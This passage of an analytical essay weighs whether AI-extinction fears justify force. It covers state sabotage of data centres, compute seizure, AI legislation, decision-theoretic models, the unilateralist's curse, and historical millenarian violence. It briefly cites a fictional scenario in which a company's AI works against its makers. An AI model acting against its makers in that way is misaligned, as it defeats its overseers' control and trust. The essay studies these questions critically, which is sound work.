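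*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that if one superpower starts a project to reach superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals have a reason to disable the project before it is finished. If the superpower loses control of the AI, its rivals may die along with everyone else, and if it keeps control, they will be at its mercy. A government that expects its rivals to disable such a project has less reason to start one. The attacking state would have no authority except its own government's decision. It would begin with espionage and covert sabotage and turn to open cyberattacks if those failed. The paper lists physical attacks on data centres as a further step but describes them as probably unnecessary.

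They believe this standoff already exists, so governments only have to recognise it. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a moratorium, and because states cannot yet check whether others are complying. But they don't think the standoff will stay stable on its own. They recommend that states tell each other how they would respond to different provocations, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistakes an ordinary AI service for a bid for superintelligence.

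The deadline in this strategy is an event with no set date. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs take over AI research entirely. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a rival that waited for proof might have no time to respond. A government could act on this reasoning because it feared losing to the other side, even if it did not fear extinction. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore weak evidence that millenarian beliefs lead to force, even though Hendrycks is a prominent AI safety researcher.

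Its critics mostly ask whether states could know when to attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. From outside, a data centre where AIs are automating research may look like any other data centre. Even with internal data and Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate the speed-up at the company only within a wide range. Foreign states relying on spies would have less information when deciding whether to risk a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. They add that AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections without revealing commercial or military secrets, but admit that this is speculative.

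The historical record only partly supports the strategy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states will attack a weapons project they fear. But only one side carried out sabotage in each case, so the cases don't show that mutual threats would keep two superpowers at peace. North Korea also built nuclear weapons despite the sabotage.

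Sabotage may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence because mutual threats slow both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race would. But if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states would have only missiles left to threaten each other with, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors foresaw part of this problem, arguing that a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

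That answer is more convincing for physical defences than for cybersecurity. Companies have good reasons to improve their cybersecurity, and many people who worry about AI, including Christiano, want them to do so much faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends security strong enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but describes keeping out a superpower as implausible. Deterrence would require companies' security to stay between those two levels for years while AI changed both attack and defence.

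### Seizing compute at home

A government can take compute from companies on its own territory with much less risk of war. The best-known example is fictional and comes from the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*. American officials learn that the leading company's AI is working against its makers, while China is only months behind. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to the leader. This raises the leader's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, so it can slow down to work on safety without losing its lead over China. *AI 2027* explicitly does not endorse many of the actions in this ending.

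The deadline matters more here than in the treaty or in deterrence. A president with several years to spare could first ask Congress for a new law or negotiate with China, but the president in the story has only months and uses the strongest power available. The seizure also does not end the race, because the chips go to a company that still intends to build superintelligence.

The Act probably would not allow this. It lets a president allocate scarce materials and make companies put government orders first. Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Companies that lost their chips would surely sue, and the case might well take longer than the few months that justified the seizure.

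Others have proposed that the government run the leading project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected it to be closer to defence contracting than to outright nationalisation, and he thought no private company should be in charge of superintelligence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and is not part of the AI safety movement, has suggested a "Manhattan Project" for AI, with the aim of beating China.

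*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how such a project would use the Defense Production Act to send chips to a compound in the American desert, and argues that it would fail. Satellites would easily find the compound, and China would not wait for the United States to gain permanent dominance or lose control of the AI. A seizure could therefore be legal in the United States and still provoke the attacks that deterrence is supposed to make unnecessary. The companies could at least appeal to American courts, but the Chinese public would have no say in a project that might endanger them just as much.

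### Limits within ordinary law

The most prominent proposals of 2026 ask for less. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but they did not ask anyone to seize or attack anything.

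In November Amodei outlined legislation that goes further. The government could block a training run that it considered too risky. Companies would have to assess how dangerous their models are, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators on their premises. They would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

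Blocking training would still involve coercion, because a law that companies could ignore would be useless. But a government would use that force under a statute, and companies could read the rule beforehand and challenge a decision in court. Amodei fears that AI will improve faster than people can check it, and the waiting period would use the law to give them more time. The fictional president in *AI 2027* instead treats the shortage of time as a reason to skip ordinary procedure.

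David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were trying to write rules to protect themselves from competitors. That is a fair worry whenever a chief executive proposes regulation for his own industry, although rules for the most advanced developers would also restrict Anthropic.

Yudkowsky sees a different weakness in national laws. When supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added to their proposal a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. This would put pressure on foreigners who had no vote on the law, though an export ban is much milder than bombing a data centre. One of his readers thought he underrated local limits, which might gain months for negotiation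 and make it easier for other countries to follow. How much they would help depends on how far behind the foreign projects are.

### What makes force lawful?

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Some of his opponents argued that anyone who really expected AI to cause extinction would have to approve of such attacks. He replied that violence by individuals could not stop AI, because other developers would carry on, and that calling for a law is different from calling for violence.

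He argues that people can foresee and avoid lawful force because it comes from a few known sources, such as a country, a state or a city, whose rules ordinary people can learn. Someone who pays their taxes can expect that nobody will shoot them over taxes. The rules may still be terrible. His example is a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest for little in return, but can at least stay safe by paying. In 2023 he had also written that some lawful force is wrong and some unlawful force is right, and that people who propose laws should admit that those laws are backed by force.

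On this definition, the MIRI treaty counts as lawful even for countries that refuse to sign it, because they can predict and avoid its use of force. But a shopkeeper can also predict and avoid a gangster's violence by paying protection money. Predictability makes force less frightening without giving anyone the right to use it. In a democracy that right comes from elections and courts, and a country outside the treaty has no equivalent. Treaty members would have to justify a strike as self-defence, which depends on their being right about the danger to their own people.

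Participants in the 2023 debates tested this by imagining that China and Russia adopted the treaty and the United States refused. Some supporters were consistent and said they would accept a strike on an American data centre once diplomacy had failed, just as they would accept one on a laboratory making an unstoppable plague. A critic thought Americans facing the same ultimatum would be more likely to hide their data centres than to shut them down. If so, the refusing state's lack of consent is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because the threat would increase the danger of war without stopping the training.

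Deterrence by sabotage is less predictable, even though governments would order every attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk. The limit therefore depends on the beliefs of the most suspicious rival, which the people running the project can't look up. Covert sabotage adds to the problem because its victims may blame a technical fault and never learn what they should have avoided. Published limits and regular inspections would make the threat more predictable, but they would also require much of the negotiation and verification that the co-authors thought made a moratorium unrealistic.

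Yudkowsky has not always respected his own distinction. Truthdig quotes his answer to someone who asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan virus laboratory in 2019. He put the chance that the laboratory had caused the pandemic at roughly 50% and said he would "probably" do it if he could do it secretly. His stated reason against doing it openly was that the loss of credibility on AGI would outweigh the benefit. The question was hypothetical and gave him hindsight, and he added that he could think of better uses for a time machine, but a secret bombing is still force that nobody can predict or avoid.

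A commenter on the 2026 essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always punish predictably and that private people who use force are always vigilantes. When Parliament took up arms against Charles I, it claimed legitimacy because the king had broken rules that Parliament was keeping. States also make exceptions to their own laws, as when prosecutors choose whom to charge. Another reader's suggestion shows how this could happen with AI. American law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret no matter who works it out, so officials might rule that a sufficiently capable model contains such information and classify it. The ruling would rest on an existing statute, but few AI companies could have foreseen it.

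A reader in Russia said he had struggled at first to understand Yudkowsky's distinction because of where he lived. He explained that Russian laws are written so that everyone breaks them. The definition of fraud covers almost any business, and prosecutors used it against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Citizens can lower their risk by staying unnoticed, but obeying the law cannot make them safe. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to well-functioning states and admits that not all real countries qualify, but his treaty would need to work in countries that don't. The Russian reader thought it might, if someone could convince Putin that AGI would kill him too. After the government failed to block private internet connections by technical means, it ordered companies to block the customers who used them, and the companies began to obey.

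## Does a short deadline make force the rational choice?

Whether force is lawful or not, it can only be justified as a way of averting catastrophe if it gives better odds than the alternatives. A small model shows what a deadline contributes to that comparison. Suppose that a catastrophe will happen in T years unless someone prevents it, and that people must choose between using force now and pursuing the slower route of laws, treaties and persuasion. Let s_F be the chance that force averts the catastrophe, and s_C(T) the chance that cooperation succeeds within T years. Force can also make things worse, by starting a nuclear war or by making rivals race harder, as Critch predicted. Let h be the chance of catastrophe that it adds. Force then offers better odds of survival only if:

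s_F − h > s_C(T)

The figures below are invented for illustration, with s_F at 5% and h at 3%.

| Time left | Force (s_F − h) | Cooperation (s_C) | Better odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 2% | 30% | Cooperation, by 28 points |
| Two years | 2% | 8% | Cooperation, by 6 points |
| Six months | 2% | 1% | Force, by 1 point |

Force is the better option only with a six-month deadline, and only by one percentage point. Its prospects are the same in every row, so the shorter deadline makes it look better only by eliminating the alternatives. A real deadline would probably make force less effective, because attackers would have less time to find every target and governments would have less time to convince each other that a strike on a data centre was not the start of a war. If haste raised h from 3% to 4%, the advantage would disappear.

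Pessimism about governments can replace the deadline entirely, since someone who gives cooperation a 1% chance even over ten years will prefer force today.

The table also assumes that people know the date. If they think either six months or two years remain, then on these figures they would have to be more than 86% sure of the shorter deadline before force gave better odds. If the alternative to six months is ten years, they would have to be about 97% sure. Even Christiano, whose predicted dates are among the earliest, is far less sure than that.

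An advocate of force might answer that a government can bomb and negotiate at the same time. Force then helps if its net gain of two points exceeds the damage it does to the negotiations. With six months left, the negotiations have almost no chance of success to lose. With ten years left, force helps only if the attack reduces the chance of cooperation by less than a fifteenth, which is hard to believe if the treaty needs the target country's signature.

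People with ten years left can also try cooperation first and keep force in reserve, unless the opportunity to use force will disappear sooner. AI projects might move underground, multiply or become much harder to hack, so that s_F falls while they wait. For a similar reason, Israel bombed the Osirak reactor before Iraq had finished it. The risk of losing the opportunity is a better argument for acting early than a short deadline, but it depends on when the target becomes too hard to hit, and it could hold even if the catastrophe were decades away.

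### The unilateralist's curse

All the values in the model are guesses, and people will guess differently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this becomes dangerous when any one person can act alone. Nick Bostrom is an Oxford philosopher who wrote much of the early work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

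In their model, every actor cares only about the common good. Each makes an honest estimate of an action's value and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead only if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If five actors could each take the action, each has an 84% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so at least one acts about 58% of the time.

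Nobody in this example is selfish or unusually careless, and the average estimate may be exactly right. But the decision falls to whoever has the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth when there are more actors. In one of the paper's examples, any of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. With the same values, the chance that at least one would wrongly do so is 97%.

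This model can represent a deadline as an increase in the size of people's errors. If having to decide quickly doubles those errors, a single actor proceeds 31% of the time, and at least one of five actors proceeds 84% of the time. Urgency therefore makes mistaken use of force more likely, even if it doesn't make anyone more willing to hurt people.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions. The winner has probably paid too much, since, as Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Similarly, if someone finds that they alone want to bomb a laboratory, among many well-informed people who could, they have evidence that their judgment may be wrong.

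The physicist Joseph Rotblat decided under a deadline to share a dangerous idea. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used, which meant that a chain reaction and an enormous explosion might be possible. At first he told no one, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in fellow scientists. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues don't say that he was wrong to speak, and think it may be too soon to know.

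The unilateralist's curse applies to AI companies as well as to people who might attack them. If several companies can build a superintelligence and most of them think it too dangerous, the most optimistic one will still build it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the chief executive of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, though the driver, unlike the executive, asks the passengers first. The curse is therefore an argument against both sabotage and racing, and citing it against only one of them is selective.

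The assumption of independent errors doesn't fit AI safety very well. Many people in the field have read the same essays and work with each other, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, five actors would be no more likely to act wrongly than one, but their agreement would also be no stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

### What a lone actor should do

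Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. Their paper describes several ways to do this, and a deadline rules out only some of them.

The most obvious way to reach a joint decision is to share evidence and reasoning until people agree. This takes time, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous to share. Voting also takes time, but in the model a majority vote among five actors comes close to the result they would get if they knew the true value. American microbiologists also acted jointly in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

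People who cannot consult anyone can still correct their own estimates. They can ask what the action is probably worth if everyone else who could take it is less enthusiastic than they are. In the paper's example, where actions are as likely to be good as bad beforehand, each of two actors should proceed only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. If the action's true value is −1, the threshold of 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead from 50% to 9%. They can also imagine a vote among everyone able to act, and go ahead only if they think a majority would approve. Both methods take a few minutes at most, so someone with six months left, or even six days, cannot cite lack of time as a reason to skip them.

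The philosophers also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". People may still believe that the group is wrong as long as they don't act on that belief. The philosophers admit that where no international law exists, national laws only move the problem up to the level of countries, because the country that thinks most highly of the action will be the one that permits it. Deterrence by sabotage has the same weakness, since the most alarmed government decides when to strike.

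Deciding who should vote is harder. A vote among those able to act leaves out the people the action will affect, as well as anyone who could have acquired the ability but judged the action too dangerous to prepare for. For example, a vote among the companies able to build a superintelligence would exclude the researchers who had refused to work on one.

### When caution is the mistake

The unilateralist's curse does not apply if only one actor can act. It is also harmless when the action is good, because too many optimists then only make it more certain that someone will act. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating the curse as a collective action problem that affects all agents. Actors who know about the curse and correct for it can avoid most of the loss.

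The model also assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. That is doubtful for a pivotal act, whose value depends greatly on whether the company's AI does what its makers intend. A company might have good private evidence about its AI and still be a poor judge of its own fitness to rule everyone else.

Correcting too much also leads to mistakes. Suppose only one person can carry out an action with a true value of +1. If they relied on their unadjusted estimate, they would wrongly refuse 16% of the time. If they mistakenly believed that three others could also act, and so required an estimate above 1, they would wrongly refuse half the time. Someone who alone discovers that a laboratory is hiding a dangerous AI should therefore be careful about assuming that many others know and have chosen to stay silent.

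The history of dissent raises a similar worry. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most people with the same clearance presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm, because most people used to be far too deferential and the curse pushed dissent closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, treats this concession as a reason to reject the principle. But a rule could allow leaks like Ellsberg's, which give the public information and let it decide what to do, and still forbid destroying a data centre, which makes the decision for everyone.

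The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council or treaties that every signatory must ratify. If a treaty to halt AI would benefit everyone by +1 and five powers had to approve it, the same arithmetic gives a 58% chance that at least one would wrongly refuse. This is a fair reason for advocates of force to think that s_C is low, but it is also a reason to design treaties that can take effect without unanimous consent, which would raise s_C without the use of force.

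### Do enormous stakes change the answer?

The model so far includes only the odds of survival, not the injuries force would cause. Some who accept those odds argue that the injuries hardly matter when the whole future is at stake.

If an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. Bostrom estimated conservatively that 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. As Häggström shows, counting them raises the expected toll to 10 billion, more than the world's present population. Bostrom's larger estimates include people in other galaxies and minds running on computers. Under some of those estimates, even a chance of one in 10<sup>30</sup> gives an expected toll in the trillions. By Truthdig's account, Bostrom concluded in 2013 that tiny reductions in existential risk might be morally better than saving billions of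 lives. He was working out what follows from a utilitarian view that he does not hold, but a reader could take the conclusion as advice.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström worried about such a reader. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), he imagines the CIA telling the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Nobody knows who or where he is. A president who applied Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Germany has a little over 80 million people, and the expected toll of doing nothing is more than a hundred times that number if future generations count. The attack is plainly insane if only living people count, because the expected toll of doing nothing is then 8,000.

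Torres sees this story as "eerily similar" to Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on data centres at the risk of nuclear war. Both accept an enormous number of deaths to prevent extinction, but the president attacks because of a tiny probability, while Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if nobody intervenes. He could be badly wrong about the facts without making the error in the story. Häggström also objects to how Torres uses his work, complaining in a comment collected in *All of Olle Häggström's Comments + Replies* that Torres has repeatedly given the misleading impression that he opposes longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

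Häggström's first answer to his own story was that destroying Germany would increase the risk of a global nuclear war, and so of extinction, by more than one in a million. This is h again. To include the stakes in the model, let V be the value of humanity's survival and c the direct harm that force does. Force is then better only if:

V × (s_F − h − s_C(T)) > c

A large enough V makes c negligible, which is how the president justifies killing 80 million people. But V multiplies h as well as s_F, so if the attack adds more risk than it removes, a larger V makes it worse. If the president can't tell whether the attack would raise or lower the risk of extinction by a millionth, knowing that the future is very large doesn't help him decide whether to launch it.

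That answer depends on the attack risking a wider war, and someone could alter the story to remove that risk. Häggström also did not want to rely on world leaders to make such calculations correctly. He ultimately accepted that some acts are wrong no matter how much future value is at stake.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, gives a different defence in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*. He points out that the German case is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and that people can care about future generations without being consequentialists. He also thinks the real probabilities are far higher than one in a million. The philosopher Toby Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks that good policies, such as arms control, might reduce it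 by 1 to 10%. With these figures, the argument no longer depends on multiplying tiny chances by huge populations. The moral problem remains, however, because someone who thinks a massacre would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points has a stronger reason to commit it than Häggström's president had.

Decision theorists still disagree about whether anyone should multiply tiny probabilities by vast outcomes. Häggström now thinks arguments about AI don't need to do this. He considers longtermism an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030. He puts the risk above 10%, which implies more than 800 million expected deaths among living people alone.

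A toll that high is a strong reason to stop taking the risk, but a much weaker reason to attack those who take it. A company that delays its own model adds little to h, while a state that bombs a data centre may add a great deal. The case against taking the risk also gets stronger each time the risk is repeated. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for advanced AI because it might save humanity from other dangers. If companies accepted a 2% risk with each new model, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. The same would be true after 23 acts of force if each added a 3% risk.

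### Policing the world in advance

Bostrom later considered a kind of force that governments would put in place long before an emergency. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

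Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in 1933. He can't persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government closes physics departments, students will wonder what the danger is, and some will work it out. Someone who opposes the ban may publish the secret on principle, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, the authorities ban glass, raid homes and execute people for owning the wrong materials after a few cities are destroyed.

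Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade.

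The Next Web (2019) lists the four remedies Bostrom considers: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the world would need real-time surveillance of everybody to have a general ability to survive "black balls" (technologies that destroy civilization by default) that individuals could use. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes his conclusion that there is a "pro tanto" reason, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing.

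Bostrom's argument also has a deadline, but nobody knows when it is. Some protections would have to exist before the dangerous invention, so waiting for clear evidence might mean waiting too long. He therefore recommends building institutions in quiet times, including better ways to settle international disputes. His argument does not support a sudden attack by whoever is most afraid. It could still support an oppressive world government, and the model should include in h the danger that such a government might be permanent and might itself destroy much of humanity's future.

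*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe, and that technology need not keep advancing regardless of what people decide. In Bostrom's example, however, one such person is enough. Belfield's objection that watching every citizen would bring little benefit is more damaging. Existential risks so far have come mainly from armed forces and large companies, and he expects the same of AI. This fits AI now, because training the most capable models takes huge data centres that inspectors can find. It would fit less well if better algorithms let a small group train a dangerous AI on ordinary computers. One reason to limit large developers is to avoid having to choose between watching everyone and accepting the risk of catastrophe.

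### Rules against acting for the greater good

Yudkowsky answered the case for acting alone in 2008, before most of this debate. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he argues that humans evolved to seize power while sincerely believing that they do it for everyone's benefit. A young revolutionary honestly thinks that the old rulers are corrupt and that he would do better. Once in power he behaves as they did, because the ancestors who did so left more descendants. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He argues that people who know this about themselves should not seize power for the good of the tribe even when doing so would benefit the tribe, a rule that would otherwise look absurd.

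He applies this to the thought experiment in which killing one innocent person will certainly save five. He grants that a mind without these corruptions could be right to kill. But he denies that a human could ever be in that position, because no human can be certain that the killing is the only way and will work. When someone concludes that they should commit murder, their reasoning has most likely gone wrong.

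In the unilateralist's curse, errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. But if people are biased towards plans that give them power or make them heroes, the average estimate will be too high as well as the highest one, and five such actors will do worse than 58%. A majority vote among them won't fully correct a bias they share. An emergency probably makes the bias worse, because it gives them an excuse to skip the checks that might expose it.

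Yudkowsky does not apply the rule to laws and treaties, although officials have the same evolved brains as everyone else. The best defence of this exception is that courts, elections and negotiations force people to justify themselves to others who don't share their ambitions. The exception is harder to defend where those checks are weak. His remark about the Wuhan laboratory shows how easily someone who knows the rule can set it aside in a hypothetical case.

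The strongest objection starts from Yudkowsky's own defense of the rule, which is that breaking it usually turns out badly. If that is why people should keep the rule, they should break it when keeping it would turn out worse, and human extinction is the clearest example. A person who let everyone die to avoid the risk of self-deception would seem to care more about having done no wrong than about the people the rule protects.

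Yudkowsky can reply that "this time everyone will die unless I act" is what a corrupted mind would come up with. An exception for extinction would be open to everyone who believed extinction was near, so the rule would hardly restrain them. This reply is good but incomplete, because someone may eventually believe this and be right. We can compare the rule with and without the exception, across everyone who would use it. Suppose an attack by someone who is right cuts the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, and an attack by someone who is wrong raises it by three. Allowing the exception then reduces the danger only if more than three in eight of the people who invoke it are right. Nobody knows that proportion for AI, and the closest evidence comes from earlier people who were convinced that the fate of the world depended on their using force.

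## How did violent millenarian movements justify force?

Three Christian movements in early modern Germany and England and one Japanese movement in the 1990s left unusually full records of why they thought the approaching end of the world entitled them to kill. All four were wrong about the end. They can't be used to estimate how often such beliefs lead to violence, because historians remember them for being violent. But their sermons, letters and tracts show how believers moved from expecting the end to using force, and which parts of their reasoning depended on the end being near.

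### Thomas Müntzer and the time of harvest

Thomas Müntzer was a German priest who began as an ally of Martin Luther. *A Biographical Sketch* reports that many Germans around 1500 thought they were living at the end of time, and that the Ottoman conquests in south-eastern Europe in the 1520s seemed to confirm it. After the town council of Zwickau dismissed him in 1521, Müntzer went to Prague and wrote a manifesto. In it he wrote that God "has hired me for his harvest" and that he had sharpened his sickle (translation from *The collected works of Thomas Müntzer*, 1988).

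The harvest comes from a parable in Matthew's gospel. An enemy sows weeds in a farmer's wheat, and the servants offer to pull them up. The farmer tells them to leave both until the harvest, because they might uproot the wheat as well. Christians had often taken this as a reason to leave heretics and sinners for God to judge. But the farmer's order applies only until the harvest, so someone who believed the harvest had come could use force against heretics and sinners without disobeying the parable.

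Müntzer set out the whole argument on 13 July 1524, in a sermon to Duke Johann of Saxony at the castle in Allstedt, the small town where he was pastor. The sermon, translated under the title *From Reformer to Revolutionary*, was on the second chapter of Daniel. In that chapter, a king dreams of a statue made of gold, silver, brass and iron, with feet of iron and clay. A stone that no hand has cut smashes the statue and grows to fill the earth. Christians read the metals as a series of empires. Müntzer identified the feet with the empire of his own day and said its end was already "in full swing". He also said God was using visions to show many of the elect that a great change was imminent and inevitable.

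Müntzer wanted the princes to use force against the enemies of the gospel. In his letter to the Romans, Paul tells subjects to obey their rulers, and then says that rulers bear the sword to punish the wicked. Preachers usually stressed obedience, but Müntzer put punishment first, so that a prince's authority depended on using his sword against these enemies. He said the princes should first offer them peace, and kill those who refused to reform. If the princes held back, "the sword will be taken from them". He added that the godless had no right to live except as the elect allowed.

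Müntzer expected Luther's followers to argue that God would destroy the Antichrist without human help, because no hand cut the stone in the Book of Daniel. He replied that God had also given the Israelites the promised land by his own power, but they had still needed swords to take it, just as people need food to live. To those who pointed out that the apostles had left pagan idols standing, he said that Peter was a timid man. He dismissed the objection that Christ killed no one as false goodness that protected the wicked.

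Müntzer changed the parable of the wheat and the tares most when he reinterpreted the reapers, almost in passing. In Matthew they are angels, but Müntzer said that the angels sharpening their sickles were the "serious servants of God". If the harvest was near, the command to wait no longer applied, but on the ordinary reading the killing would still have been left to angels. He needed the separate belief that the reapers were human to assign the killing to people.

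The princes did not take up the sword. Müntzer fled Allstedt in August 1524 and by the following spring was preaching in Mühlhausen, where he founded an armed "Eternal League of God". Meanwhile, a great revolt of peasants and townspeople had spread across southern and central Germany. The historian Günter Vogler writes in *Zur Person Thomas Müntzer* that Müntzer now saw the rebels as God's tools. To Müntzer, this meant that the sword had passed to the people, as he had warned it would.

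Müntzer's letters from these weeks survive partly because Luther printed them in *A Terrible History and Judgment of God on Thomas Müntzer*, a pamphlet of May 1525. In April Müntzer urged his old followers in Allstedt to rise, repeating "on, on, onwards" and "it is time". He told them to show no pity even if the godless begged like children, and said that three people who trusted in God need not fear a hundred thousand. He wrote that his only worry was that foolish people would accept a false peace.

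Luther describes how that worry played out. Count Albrecht of Mansfeld had offered to negotiate with the rebels camped at Frankenhausen, and they invited him to meet them on Friday, 12 May. He was busy and suggested Sunday. Müntzer then arrived in the camp, took the delay as a sign of fear, and made sure nobody answered. He wrote to Albrecht himself, signing the letter "with the Sword of Gideon", and in another letter gave Albrecht's brother Ernst until that evening to reply. Luther was Müntzer's bitter enemy and is the source for the abandoned meeting, but the letters he printed fit his account. On Monday the princes' army destroyed the camp within minutes. Luther counted more than 5,000 dead, and *A Biographical Sketch* gives 6,000. The princes captured Müntzer and had him beheaded on 27 May.

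Luther thought Müntzer's defeat proved that God had never spoken through him. Like Müntzer, he believed he was living in the last days, but he concluded that subjects should obey their rulers and leave the Antichrist to God. He accepted bloodshed by rulers, and had urged the princes to crush the rebels without mercy.

Müntzer's reasoning explains much less about why the peasants rose. The revolt began in Stühlingen, far from Thuringia, after a countess made her serfs gather snail shells for use as thread bobbins, according to *Summer of Fire and Blood*, the London Review of Books' review of Lyndal Roper's 2025 history of the war. The rebels resented the taxes, fees and petty humiliations of having a lord, and had recently become convinced that these broke God's law. Roper thinks historians have exaggerated Müntzer's influence. She also found that the peasants humiliated their masters far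 more often than they killed them, as Marshall notes in *Down with the Ox Tax!*, another review of her book. Loren Goldman, a political theorist interviewed by Penn Today, says the people were already outraged and Müntzer gave them a new way to express it.

The rebels' most notorious atrocity of the war happened at Weinsberg, outside Müntzer's territory, where peasants made 24 captured knights run between rows of stabbing lances. But when the Thuringian rebels killed noble and clerical prisoners two days before the battle, Müntzer called it "divine justice". His expectation of the end was probably the main reason compromise looked like betrayal. Peasants who wanted lower dues could bargain with Count Albrecht, but he had nothing to offer people who believed the end had begun.

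### Münster, where one prophet waited and another acted

Ten years later, two leaders of the same movement expected the end at nearly the same time but drew opposite conclusions from it. They were Anabaptists, who baptised adults on a confession of faith, a practice imperial law had made punishable by death in 1529. Melchior Hoffman, a furrier turned preacher, taught that the end would come in 1533 and that Strasbourg would be the New Jerusalem. He expected a terrible war first, which godly rulers would fight while his followers preached, prayed and waited. After the authorities in the Netherlands executed some of his followers, he suspended adult baptism for two years. He welcomed his arrest by Strasbourg's council in 1533 because someone had prophesied that he would spend six months in prison before Christ returned. He died in prison about ten years later.

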